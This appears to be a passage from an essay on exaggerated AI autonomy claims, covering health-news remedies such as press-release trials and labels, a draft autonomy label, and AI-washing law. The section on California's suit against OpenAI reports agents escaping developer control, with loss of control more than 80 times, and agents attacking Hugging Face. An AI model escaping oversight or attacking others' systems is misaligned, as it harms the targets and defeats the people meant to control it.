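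This evidence is suggestive, but Leach chose examples to illustrate themes and didn't count how often caveats were kept. Another of the examples is weaker because Senator Dick Durbin kept his caveats, speaking of AI's "positive potential" and saying drug companies "could" use it. These claims were also about benefits, so they are only indirect evidence of how senators treat claims about autonomy.

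Politicians probably keep the industry arguments that suit them, rather than simply believing what companies tell them. At the hearings, Blumenthal said he didn't expect anyone to pause AI development, because companies were in a "gold rush", and several witnesses and senators warned against losing ground to China. Leach attributes these views to the industry's influence. But by September 2026 several heads of AI companies had joined a call to slow down, and Trump resisted it with the argument about China. If politicians only repeated what companies said, he should have changed his mind when they did.

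Nobody appears to have repeated Leach's analysis for 2025 and 2026, when companies made their boldest claims about autonomy, but a few cases can be traced. Anthropic's spying report reached at least one US senator, to whom LeCun was replying when he complained about "dubious studies". Anthropic addressed its June essay partly to governments, asking for the option to slow development. In September, Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns on AI risk, brought Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of model research into the policy debate. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Aguirre points to Anthropic's charts as evidence that research is getting "closer and closer to fully autonomous", and calls this probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The 26% was a share of supervised work, so the charts support a trend towards autonomy but don't show how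 near full autonomy is.

Other official statements don't depend on a particular figure. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until rules are in place, including mandatory safeguards and testing. He could have made the same call whether Claude led 5% or 50% of Anthropic's research. Exaggeration would do more damage under a law that applied only above a measured level of automation, like the threshold in Anthropic's own scaling policy, because a small error could decide whether the law applied.

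### False alarms and ignored warnings

Inflated claims about AI may cause the public to panic, investors to waste money and governments to pass bad laws. People who dismiss true claims as marketing may fail to prepare for something dangerous. Most people in this debate worry much more about one of these risks than the other.

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, a paper about anti-AI protest, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) call the current alarm about AI a moral panic, a sociologist's term for public outrage far out of proportion to the harm. Moral panics usually begin with politicians or newspapers condemning some outside group, but here, they argue, company heads raise the alarm about their own products. The alarm works as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful, and it helps the companies raise money and win cheap energy. Talk of autonomous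 AI also hides the people who build and run the systems, which gives the public a scapegoat.

Luccioni and LaCroix see protests with unclear targets as a result of exaggerated claims about AI autonomy. Activists have thrown acid-filled balloons at a data centre in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

The evidence for this argument is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that stories of catastrophe distract readers from present harms. Carro and Lagnado's results give some support to the scapegoat argument, because describing the AI as choosing its methods took blame off the user. But Quinnipiac's respondents feared people misusing AI more than they feared autonomous agents, so the public still recognizes the role people play. Anyone who uses the word "panic" is also assuming that the threat is overblown, which is the point in dispute.

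David Sacks and Yann LeCun complain that companies warn of danger in order to get rules that hurt their competitors. This can be true even when the warning is sincere, since a company may be right about a risk and still propose the remedy that suits it best. That is a good reason for people outside these companies to write the rules.

Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, calls the worry about recursive self-improvement an unfounded panic, while granting that the idea is concerning on its face. However, METR had estimated a month earlier that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and had attributed most of the speedup to AI.

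On the other side, *Big bang, low bar*, an essay from 2024, answers a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. The reasoning behind a "low bar" can be written down. Let p be the probability that a warning is true, M the cost of ignoring a true warning and F the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is the better bet on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

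If ignoring a true warning would do 99 times as much harm as acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile when the warning is more than 1% likely to be true. Calling the danger speculative doesn't answer this argument, because a speculative danger can easily be more than 1% likely.

The formula also helps show where people disagree. Luccioni and LaCroix think p is low. Trump thinks F is high, because slowing down could give China the lead. Sacks and LeCun would also say F is high, since a bad law that protects large companies is hard to repeal.

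*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, can be read as an attempt to lower F. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Developing these tools requires much less sacrifice than slowing down, so it makes sense at a lower probability of danger. The signatories know more than most outsiders about how much AI contributes to research. But they also work for companies that gain from looking powerful, so the number of signatures alone doesn't show how likely the danger is.

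Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the two sides in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. In the formula, resilience lowers M, the damage done if a warning is true and nobody acted on it. Much of it would be useful even if the companies' boldest claims were false. But if AI research speeds up as much as Anthropic fears, institutions may not have time to reform.

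So far, alarm has produced more worry than political pressure, at least among voters. More than nine in ten of Jain's respondents who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups that want to mobilise people, so they had reason to find out which messages work. Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people care more about present harms.

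False alarms make true warnings easier to ignore. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its maker always warns the public when it is. If the company also issues a warning for one in ten of its safe models, a warning should raise the readers' estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%. If it warns about half of its safe models, the estimate should rise only to about 18%. If it warns about every model, a warning gives no information and the estimate should stay at 10%.

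It is sensible to ignore warnings from a company that always issues them, but the danger is still as likely as it was before the company spoke, so estimates of it should not drop to zero. People who dismiss the claims as marketing often overlook this and treat a warning they can't trust as evidence that the model is safe.

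## Remedies tested in health and science news

Company warnings would be more informative if companies exaggerated less. Health researchers have tried several ways to bring press releases and news stories closer to the evidence. In the strongest test, researchers changed real press releases before reporters saw them, so it gives better evidence about cause than comparisons of finished releases and stories, such as the 2014 study of British universities.

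### A trial that changed the wording

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases about health research. Nine British press offices, at universities, journals and research funders, sent in their drafts just before release. The researchers, mostly from the Cardiff group that had run the earlier studies, randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups.

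For one group they suggested wording that matched the causal claim to the type of study. If a study had only observed people, the headline and main claim should say, for example, that wine "may increase" or "is associated with" the risk of cancer. After an experiment, the release could say that wine "increases" the risk. For another group they suggested stating what the study design could show, such as that an observational study can't establish that wine caused the cancers. A third group got both suggestions. The control group got an irrelevant one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink".

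The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. They accepted 41% of those for headlines, 60% of those for main claims and 59% of the statements about cause. But of the 144 releases in the two groups assigned to receive better-matched claims, 55 already had them and 30 made no causal claim. The offices accepted corrections to 35 of the remaining 59, so the trial changed the main claim in only about a quarter of the 144 releases.

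The four groups therefore ended up similar. Main claims matched the evidence in 91% of the releases assigned to get that help and 82% of the others. Headlines matched it in 76% and 70%, respectively. The gap was wider for statements about cause, which appeared in 40% of the releases assigned to get one and 17% of the others.

### Two sets of results

Adams and colleagues found 2,257 news stories based on the releases. Two coders who didn't know which group a release belonged to graded each story. The researchers analysed the results separately by assigned group and by the wording the press office actually used.

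| What the news story had | Assigned to get the suggestion | Not assigned | Release used the wording | Release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about whether the study shows cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

Comparing releases by assigned group keeps the benefit of randomisation, because only chance and the suggestions can explain a difference. The differences were small, and only the one for headlines was statistically significant. Even that result is odd, because matching headlines were most common when a release got both suggestions (62%), but slightly less common when it got only the suggestion about matching claims (49%) than in the control group (52%).

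Comparing the press releases by the wording they used shows large differences, all significant. But in this comparison the press offices chose the wording, so the result has the same weakness as the earlier observational studies. An office that words its claims carefully may also give reporters better answers on the phone.

A rough calculation shows how the two sets of results fit together. Suppose the wording of a release is entirely responsible for the differences in the right-hand columns. The effect of assignment on the news should then be the change in the releases multiplied by the effect of the wording:

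headlines: (0.76 − 0.70) × (60 − 32) ≈ 1.7 points

main claims: (0.91 − 0.82) × (67 − 39) ≈ 2.5 points

statements about cause: (0.40 − 0.17) × (20 − 1) ≈ 4.4 points

The trial measured 4, 2 and 5 points, about what one would expect if careful wording carries over into the news. For main claims and statements about cause, however, the results are also compatible with no effect. The trial shows fairly clearly that sending suggestions to press offices that are already careful changes the news very little. It is weaker evidence that careful wording itself works, although that is still the likelier explanation, since reporters read the releases.

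In an experiment for the doctoral thesis *Examining exaggerated claims in science communication*, however, Bratton (2018) found that the wording of press releases made no difference to the stories journalism students wrote from them. The releases differed only in their wording. Bratton suspects the students treated the task as a class exercise, which seems plausible, but the result is a reason not to take the 20-fold and larger differences in the observational data at face value.

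Careful wording didn't reduce the press offices' news coverage much. When releases were compared by assigned group, 55% got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested better-matched claims, though the confidence interval is compatible with a loss of about nine percentage points. When the researchers had suggested a statement about cause, 53% got into the news, against 56% when they hadn't, which was not a significant difference. When releases were compared by the wording they used, those with a statement about cause got into the news more often (66% against 52%), perhaps because they were about more newsworthy studies.

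### Offices that were already changing

The press offices in the trial had improved before they received any suggestions. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of their releases about observational studies included a caveat about causation, but more than 30% of the drafts they sent to the trial did. They may have written more carefully because researchers were watching, or perhaps only offices that were already improving volunteered.

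Publicity may have helped too. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from before and after the 2014 study came out that December. The releases came from the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*, which had published the 2014 study. Overstated causal claims fell from 28% of releases in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015. However, the rate in 2011 had been 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

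The fall in overstated news stories, from 30% to 20%, was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues explain that a larger fall was unlikely because about 70% of stories overstate the claim when the press release does, and about 15% do so when it doesn't. Halving the rate in releases should therefore lower the rate in news only from about 30% to 22%. Even if every release were accurate, about 15% of stories would still overstate the claim.

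AI companies could copy the Cardiff trial's method by letting outsiders suggest changes to draft announcements. They would also need an agreed rule for which wording the evidence supports. Health research has such a rule, since researchers generally accept that an experiment supports a stronger causal claim than an observational study. There is no equivalent rule for when a company can say that an AI "helped", "led" or "built" something.

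### Whether caveats put people off

There is little evidence that reporters ignore caveats or that caveats bore readers, though writers often leave them out for these reasons. In the 2016 study by Sumner and colleagues, news stories fairly often repeated caveats about causal claims and health advice. Stories included one 47% of the time when the press release did and 8.5% of the time when it didn't.

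The study also looked at justifications, or statements of why research supports a strong conclusion, for example that it covered children from all social backgrounds when earlier research hadn't. A justification for a causal claim appeared in 48% of stories when the press release had one and in about 4% when it didn't. Justifications are useful for claims that are true but hard to believe. A company with good evidence that its agent finished a week's work can put the evidence next to the claim, and reporters will quite often use it.

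Sumner and colleagues warned that caveats might work only because they were rare, and that reporters could start to ignore them if every release had one. The later trial somewhat supports this worry. Caveats were more common in its releases, and only 20% of the stories based on releases with a statement about cause repeated it, compared with 46% for causal caveats in the 2016 data. But the trial counted only statements about whether the study's design could show cause, and this narrower definition would lower the figure by itself.

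Readers don't seem to mind caveats either. Bott and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. According to Adams and colleagues, readers of stories with caveats saw the researchers as less confident but were no less interested.

This is close to ideal for a university, since its press office mainly wants people to read about the research. An AI company about to sell shares already has the public's interest and may care more about appearing confident, in which case the same finding would give it a reason to leave the caveat out.

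Where a caveat appears also matters. Press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* thought it important for a release to contain caveats, but did not necessarily think their position was important. But journalists have repeatedly said that the public is unlikely to read a whole article. Adams and colleagues put their statements at the earliest point in the release where they fitted, and the coverage of Anthropic's June essay suggests that companies should do the same.

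### Labels on press releases

A label on a press release can show reporters what kind of evidence is behind a claim before they read it. The Science Media Centre, a press office for science in Britain, launched a voluntary labelling scheme for medical research on the advice of the Academy of Medical Sciences. The centre's *AMS press release labelling system for new medical research* (2024) sets out the rules.

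Press officers put up to three labels at the top of a release. Two show whether the research is peer-reviewed and what type of evidence it is, such as a randomised trial, an observational study, a survey or an opinion piece. The third, when it applies, shows whether the study was in people, animals, human embryos or cells. The guidance also ties wording to the labels, so a release labelled "observational study" should use "might reduce" instead of "reduces". A supporter quoted in Times Higher Education's *Labelling system for press releases aims to reduce exaggeration* stressed that the labels are "not a kite mark", meaning they don't certify the research as good.

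The only evaluation of the labels seems to be a survey of users. Lethbridge, who worked at the Science Media Centre, reported the answers of 29 press officers in *the labelling system for medical research press releases*. Most said the labels made little or no difference. Five said the labels had changed their language or might have, and two had decided against issuing a release. About a quarter thought their headlines had changed or might have. One said they glanced at the labels whenever a draft headline sounded too certain, and softened it if the study was only observational.

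These volunteers were describing their own work, and nobody measured the news coverage. The BMJ, which uses the labels, writes that it worked with Cardiff University to test whether labelling leads to more accurate reporting and that "the results were positive". Cardiff's published trial tested wording and statements about cause, which are related to labels but different, so the journal's account goes beyond the published evidence.

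Labels would probably do little for readers even if newspapers printed them. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments with labels on news stories. Readers paid little attention to the labels and found the stories no more or less credible. They remembered a label better when it explained the type of story. If labels help, they probably do so by making the people who write the releases and stories stop and think.

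The British scheme is designed for familiar types of study, which AI announcements often lack. Anthropic's poll of 130 employees would get the labels "not peer-reviewed" and "survey", and Amodei's forecast about code would get "opinion". But no label fits a count of lines of code in a company's records, and the list of subjects has no category for software. Even in medicine, around half of the press officers in Lethbridge's survey had at some point needed to invent a study type.

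The peer-review label would give reporters almost no information. Under the scheme, only studies that outside experts have reviewed for a journal count as "peer-reviewed", so a system card that nobody outside the company had examined would get the same label as one of METR's reviews.

### Rules for abstracts

Some exaggeration begins in the paper, as Yavchitz and colleagues found with spin in abstracts. Medical journals have a checklist, CONSORT for Abstracts, of what the abstract of a randomised trial should report, such as the number of participants and any harms. Ghimire, Kyung and colleagues (2012) explain in *Assessment of adherence to the CONSORT statement for quality of reports* that the checklist exists because readers often judge a trial by its abstract alone.

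Abstracts have improved since the checklist came out, though slowly. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* scored abstracts out of 18 and found that the average rose from 6.9 to 8.2. Journals that had endorsed the checklist ended up with almost the same scores as those that hadn't, so endorsement alone probably did little. The leading general medical journals improved much more, from 56% of the maximum score in 2012 to 76% in 2014.

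The editors' role may explain that difference. *Reporting of critical care trial abstracts* cites a study by Hopewell and colleagues that followed major general medical journals over time and suggested that implementing the checklist had improved their abstracts. None of the four journals in the critical care paper endorsed the checklist, and neither did any of the ten journals in *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts*, a study of nursing research. A complete abstract can still exaggerate, because the checklist covers what an abstract includes, not how strongly it states its conclusions.

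The opening summary and highlighted quotations in an AI announcement serve the same purpose as a paper's abstract. A rule requiring them to repeat the baseline and the main caveat would have caught the discrepancies in Anthropic's June essay. A company could adopt this rule immediately, but it has no outside editor who could reject a summary that breaks it.

### Making authors answer for the release

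Ben Goldacre, a doctor who wrote *Bad Science*, proposed a stricter remedy in an editorial that accompanied the 2014 study. The New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings* (2014) quotes him as calling press releases "a key part of the publication of the science". He wanted authors to answer for exaggerated claims, releases to include references, and journals to publish letters and commentary about misleading releases, as they do about papers.

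Some of the science communicators who responded wanted scientists to be more involved in writing releases. The evidence for that is poor, since releases that scientists have approved are often exaggerated. Goldacre's proposal is better because it penalizes exaggeration by making scientists defend it later in print, beside the paper. No study appears to have tested whether this works.

This remedy depends on a journal, which can publish a complaint against the author's wishes. An AI company publishes both the announcement and the technical report on its own website. It could still adopt part of the remedy by linking every claim in an announcement to the supporting passage in the system card and correcting the two together.

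Such links would have let readers of Anthropic's shorter post on the hacking campaign see that the full report also gives the 80 to 90% figure as a share of tactical operations. But they would not help with claims made in interviews, which include some of the boldest, such as Amodei's "absolutely true".

### HealthNewsReview

Unlike the remedies described so far, reviewing news stories doesn't need the cooperation of whoever issues the claim. Gary Schwitzer, a former CNN reporter, started HealthNewsReview in 2006, modeled on the Australian site Media Doctor. His reviewers gave stories about treatments up to five stars, using a 10-point checklist that included the costs, the quality of the evidence and a comparison with existing treatments. They later reviewed press releases too.

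Undark's *With Funding Scarce, HealthNewsReview.org Hurtles Toward Closure* (2018) reports journalists' mixed opinions of the site. Julia Belluz, a health correspondent at Vox, told the magazine that she and her colleagues "really took those reviews to heart". Maggie Fox of NBC News called the site's tone "mean-spirited". She also objected that the reviewers didn't ask journalists for comment and that the checklist required more detail than many newsrooms had space for.

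It is harder to show that the site improved the news. *Quality of information in news media reports* (Oxman, Larun and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 44 studies of health reporting and found that the site's final results, from 2,610 ratings, did not differ notably from its earlier ones. According to Nieman Lab, fewer than 40% of the stories adequately covered harms or the quality of the evidence.

The Australian results are slightly more encouraging. *Media Reporting of Health Interventions* (Wilson, Bonevski and colleagues, 2009) analysed 1,230 Media Doctor reviews from 2004 to 2008. Between the first and second parts of that period, the share of stories that described harms adequately rose from 13% to 18%, and the share that quantified benefits adequately rose from 29% to 36%. Average scores rose significantly only for online news. The study had no comparison group of unreviewed outlets, so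 Media Doctor may not have caused the gains. HealthNewsReview's results also lack a comparison group, so the fact that they were flat doesn't show that it failed, because health news could have got worse without it.

HealthNewsReview stopped for lack of money. It had lost its first funder in 2013, and Schwitzer ran it for 19 months with no grant and no salary. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation then gave it $1.3 million for two years and renewed the grant once. By 2018 the site cost $850,000 a year, and Schwitzer thought it needed at least $1 million. He approached at least 25 possible funders without success. The grant ended that year, and the site went offline in late 2022, according to Consilium Scientific's *Gary Schwitzer*.

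Reviewers could do the same for AI news without any company's permission, by comparing a story with the announcement and the system card. Several of Media Doctor's criteria would need no changes, such as whether the story quantified the benefits, consulted independent experts and went beyond the press release. But a review took about two weeks to appear, and by then most readers have moved on to the next announcement. Funding would also be a problem, since the most obvious funders are the companies the stories cover. The documents used to check the stories might also exaggerate.

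### A draft label for autonomy claims

The author devised the label below as an illustration. No company uses it, and nobody has tested it. It keeps the British scheme's three-part format but replaces peer review with who checked the claim, and the subject of the study with what people did.

- **Checked by:** the company only, outsiders who saw part of the data, or outsiders who saw all the data they asked for.
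- **Evidence:** company records, a scored test, a staff survey, an estimate, or a statement without data.
- **People's part:** what people chose, did and checked, in a few words.

Applied to claims that have already come up, it would look like this:

| Claim | Checked by | Evidence | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Company only | Company records | Not measured |
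| Research staff produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview | Company only | Survey of 130 staff | Did the work, with AI's help |
| Claude agents recovered 97% of the gap in the supervision experiment | Company only | Scored test | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric |
| AI performed 80 to 90% of a hacking campaign | Company only | Estimate from partial records | Chose targets and approved each serious step |
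| GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" | Company only | Statement without data | Used the model to debug training and do other tasks |

As in the British scheme, each label would come with a rule about wording, which could follow the five-step scale suggested earlier. The company would write that AI "helped" if people checked each stage, and that it "did" the task if they checked only the result. It would use "autonomously" only if nobody stepped in along the way, and "built itself" only if the AI also chose what to build. Under this rule, OpenAI could have written that GPT-5.3-Codex helped its engineers build it, which would still be an impressive claim.

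The part of the label about what people did is the most useful of the three and the easiest to get wrong. The company would fill it in, and even an honest author can miss some of the human contribution, as Lenat did with AM. Readers may also see no difference between "helped" and "did". The Cardiff group began with a seven-point scale for causal claims, but Bratton and colleagues report that readers consistently ranked only "can cause" and direct causal statements above the rest. The label therefore describes the human work in words instead of grading it.

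This label would be hard to test with a trial like the Cardiff one. That trial needed nine press offices to produce 312 releases, and even then the groups were too similar for a clear result. The leading AI companies make far fewer major announcements, and they could hardly label half of them at random without reporters noticing. Researchers could instead show reporters the same announcement with and without the label, then compare the headlines they write.

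## Laws against misleading claims

American regulators already act against AI washing, which means misleading customers or investors about what a company's AI does or whether it uses AI. They mostly use older statutes, applying securities law to what companies tell investors and consumer law to what they tell buyers. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has also covered what AI developers say about catastrophic risk.

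Each of these laws requires proof that a statement was false or misleading and that it was material, meaning roughly that a reasonable person would have cared about it when deciding what to do. Exaggeration alone does not violate any of them. The other requirements vary from law to law.

| | Securities law | Consumer law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the statement has to be about | Anything that matters to buying or selling a security | Anything that matters to buying a product | Catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether it follows its own safety framework |
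| Does the speaker's state of mind matter? | Yes for fraud, no for a company's own prospectus | No | Yes, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Who can bring a case | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors, investors | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state authorities | California's attorney general |

### What companies tell investors

In a fraud case, the SEC has to show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. In a case against an investment adviser, carelessness can be enough.

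The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Delphia claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Delphia also claimed in its marketing that the predictions used clients' own data. The SEC found that it didn't have the AI capabilities it described. According to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*, the misleading statements began in August 2019 and continued for years, and Delphia paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024).

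Later that year the SEC settled with another adviser, its parent company, its chief executive and a board member. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) summarises the charge as making false statements about using AI for automated trading.

In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that its AI completed online purchases without human intervention, except in rare cases where it failed. Prosecutors alleged that the AI completed effectively none of the purchases and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. Nate had raised more than $40 million. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls the case the first real test of the law on AI disclosure, since companies had settled the earlier ones. If the prosecutors are right about the facts, Saniger's claim is also unusually easy to check, because it depends on whether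 each purchase needed a person.

The rules get stricter when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has filed to do. The company must register the shares and issue a prospectus, and people who buy those shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the prospectus. Honest belief in the statement is not a defense for the company. Its directors and underwriters can escape liability if they investigated properly, so they have a strong reason to question any figure they can't trace to a record.

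A blog post is not part of the prospectus, so the ordinary fraud rules apply to it. Once the shares are trading, investors can bring a class action over a misleading post. They usually don't have to prove that they read the post, because courts can presume that the market price reflected it.

The SEC hasn't written separate rules for AI. Mayme Donahue writes on the D&O Diary blog that the agency's message in 2025 was that existing investor-protection principles are enough. In October 2026 its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the SEC was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The review may have little to do with autonomy, since PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) links it to worries about spending on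 data centres and about AI companies financing one another.

### What companies tell customers

The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decision. It doesn't have to prove intent, or that the claim fooled anyone.

Sellers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A claim made without good evidence can therefore break the law even if it later turns out to be true. This lack of evidence is very close to what makes an autonomy claim an exaggeration.

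DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen AI washing cases filed by the FTC between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight involved marketing to other businesses, so consumer law may also apply to a company that sells coding agents to software firms. The FTC kept filing cases after President Trump ordered agencies in January 2025 to revise policies that held back AI. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026), the agency has changed a good deal but still acts against deceptive claims about AI products.

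One of the thirteen was about autonomy. DLA Piper's *FTC’s latest AI-washing case* (2025) covers Air AI, which sold business coaching and an AI tool. The FTC alleged that the company deceptively claimed the tool could operate autonomously and let buyers replace employees or avoid hiring them. In March 2026 the FTC filed an agreed order that permanently bans the defendants from selling business opportunities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026). The order also included an $18 million judgment. The defendants couldn't pay it, and AI Law Wiki's *FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* (2026) reports that the FTC suspended all but $50,000.

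Orders can also let customers cancel their contracts. Evolv Technologies, which sells weapons scanners, settled a case in 2024 over claims it had made, including some about its use of AI. Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, reports that some of the schools that had bought the scanners got 60 days to cancel.

### "Autopilot"

The most useful precedent for autonomy claims is a California case against Tesla. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed a case against Tesla's licences. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could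 not drive themselves when the advertisements ran and still couldn't in December 2025.

After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings in December 2025, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

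Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing in February 2026 and avoided the suspension. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, called this about the best result Tesla could have hoped for, but pointed out that it took regulators and a judge to make the company stop.

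The case depended on what people would understand a product's name to mean. Tesla's website also warned that drivers had to supervise the features, but the DMV argued that this contradicted the claim without correcting it. The phrase "designed to" didn't excuse the sentence about trips either. This should worry an AI company that puts "autonomous" in a product's name and "with human supervision" in a footnote. But a regulator of AI agents would be at a disadvantage, because California already had a legal definition of an autonomous vehicle, while no law defines when a model has done a researcher's job by itself.

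### Statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are also liable for misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

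*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be able to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape from the control of the developer or user, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition therefore includes autonomy, but a claim about autonomy falls under the clause only if it bears on a disaster of this size.

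Lawmakers weakened the clause before it passed. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, one amendment exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer can be badly wrong about a danger without breaking the law. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that can face the penalty.

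A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the clause on misleading statements encourages companies to stay silent, because a company that never mentions catastrophic risk in interviews can't mislead anyone about it. The objection is somewhat persuasive for interviews but less so for official documents, since the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The good-faith exemption should also protect most honest remarks.

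New York's RAISE Act has a very similar clause, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. Legislators cut the penalties to up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

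The European Union's AI Act has no direct equivalent to California's law. The European Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it misleading information in response to a request. That maximum is far above California's, but it doesn't cover statements to the public. For misleading advertising, the EU relies on its general consumer law.

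### California against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, didn't apply. Mayer Brown's summary suggests this may be because the law counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. At the end of September, the California Attorney General announced a formal demand for evidence from OpenAI (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

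California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53's false-statement clause by early December. Bonta's choice of laws is easy to understand, because under the Unfair Competition Law the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to tie the statement to a billion-dollar disaster or disprove the company's good faith.

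California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had got out. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

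The state alleges that OpenAI understated AI autonomy by telling the public that people were more in control than they were. In the complaint, Bonta calls the agents autonomous but dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. Florida's attorney general, who sued in June, likewise accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe", but that case is about harm to ChatGPT's users.

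### Forecasts, opinions and vague praise

Most of AI companies' autonomy claims would probably survive a challenge under all of these laws. One example is Amodei's forecast in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. An investor challenging a forecast generally has to show that the speaker didn't believe it or gave a misleading account of its basis. For companies whose shares already trade, a federal safe harbour also blocks most private lawsuits over forecasts that come with specific warnings.

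The safe harbour doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so the same forecast would be riskier in a prospectus. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an honest opinion in a prospectus can still be misleading if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If a company wrote that it believed AI would do all its research within a year, but didn't mention that its own trials suggested otherwise, buyers could sue over the omission.

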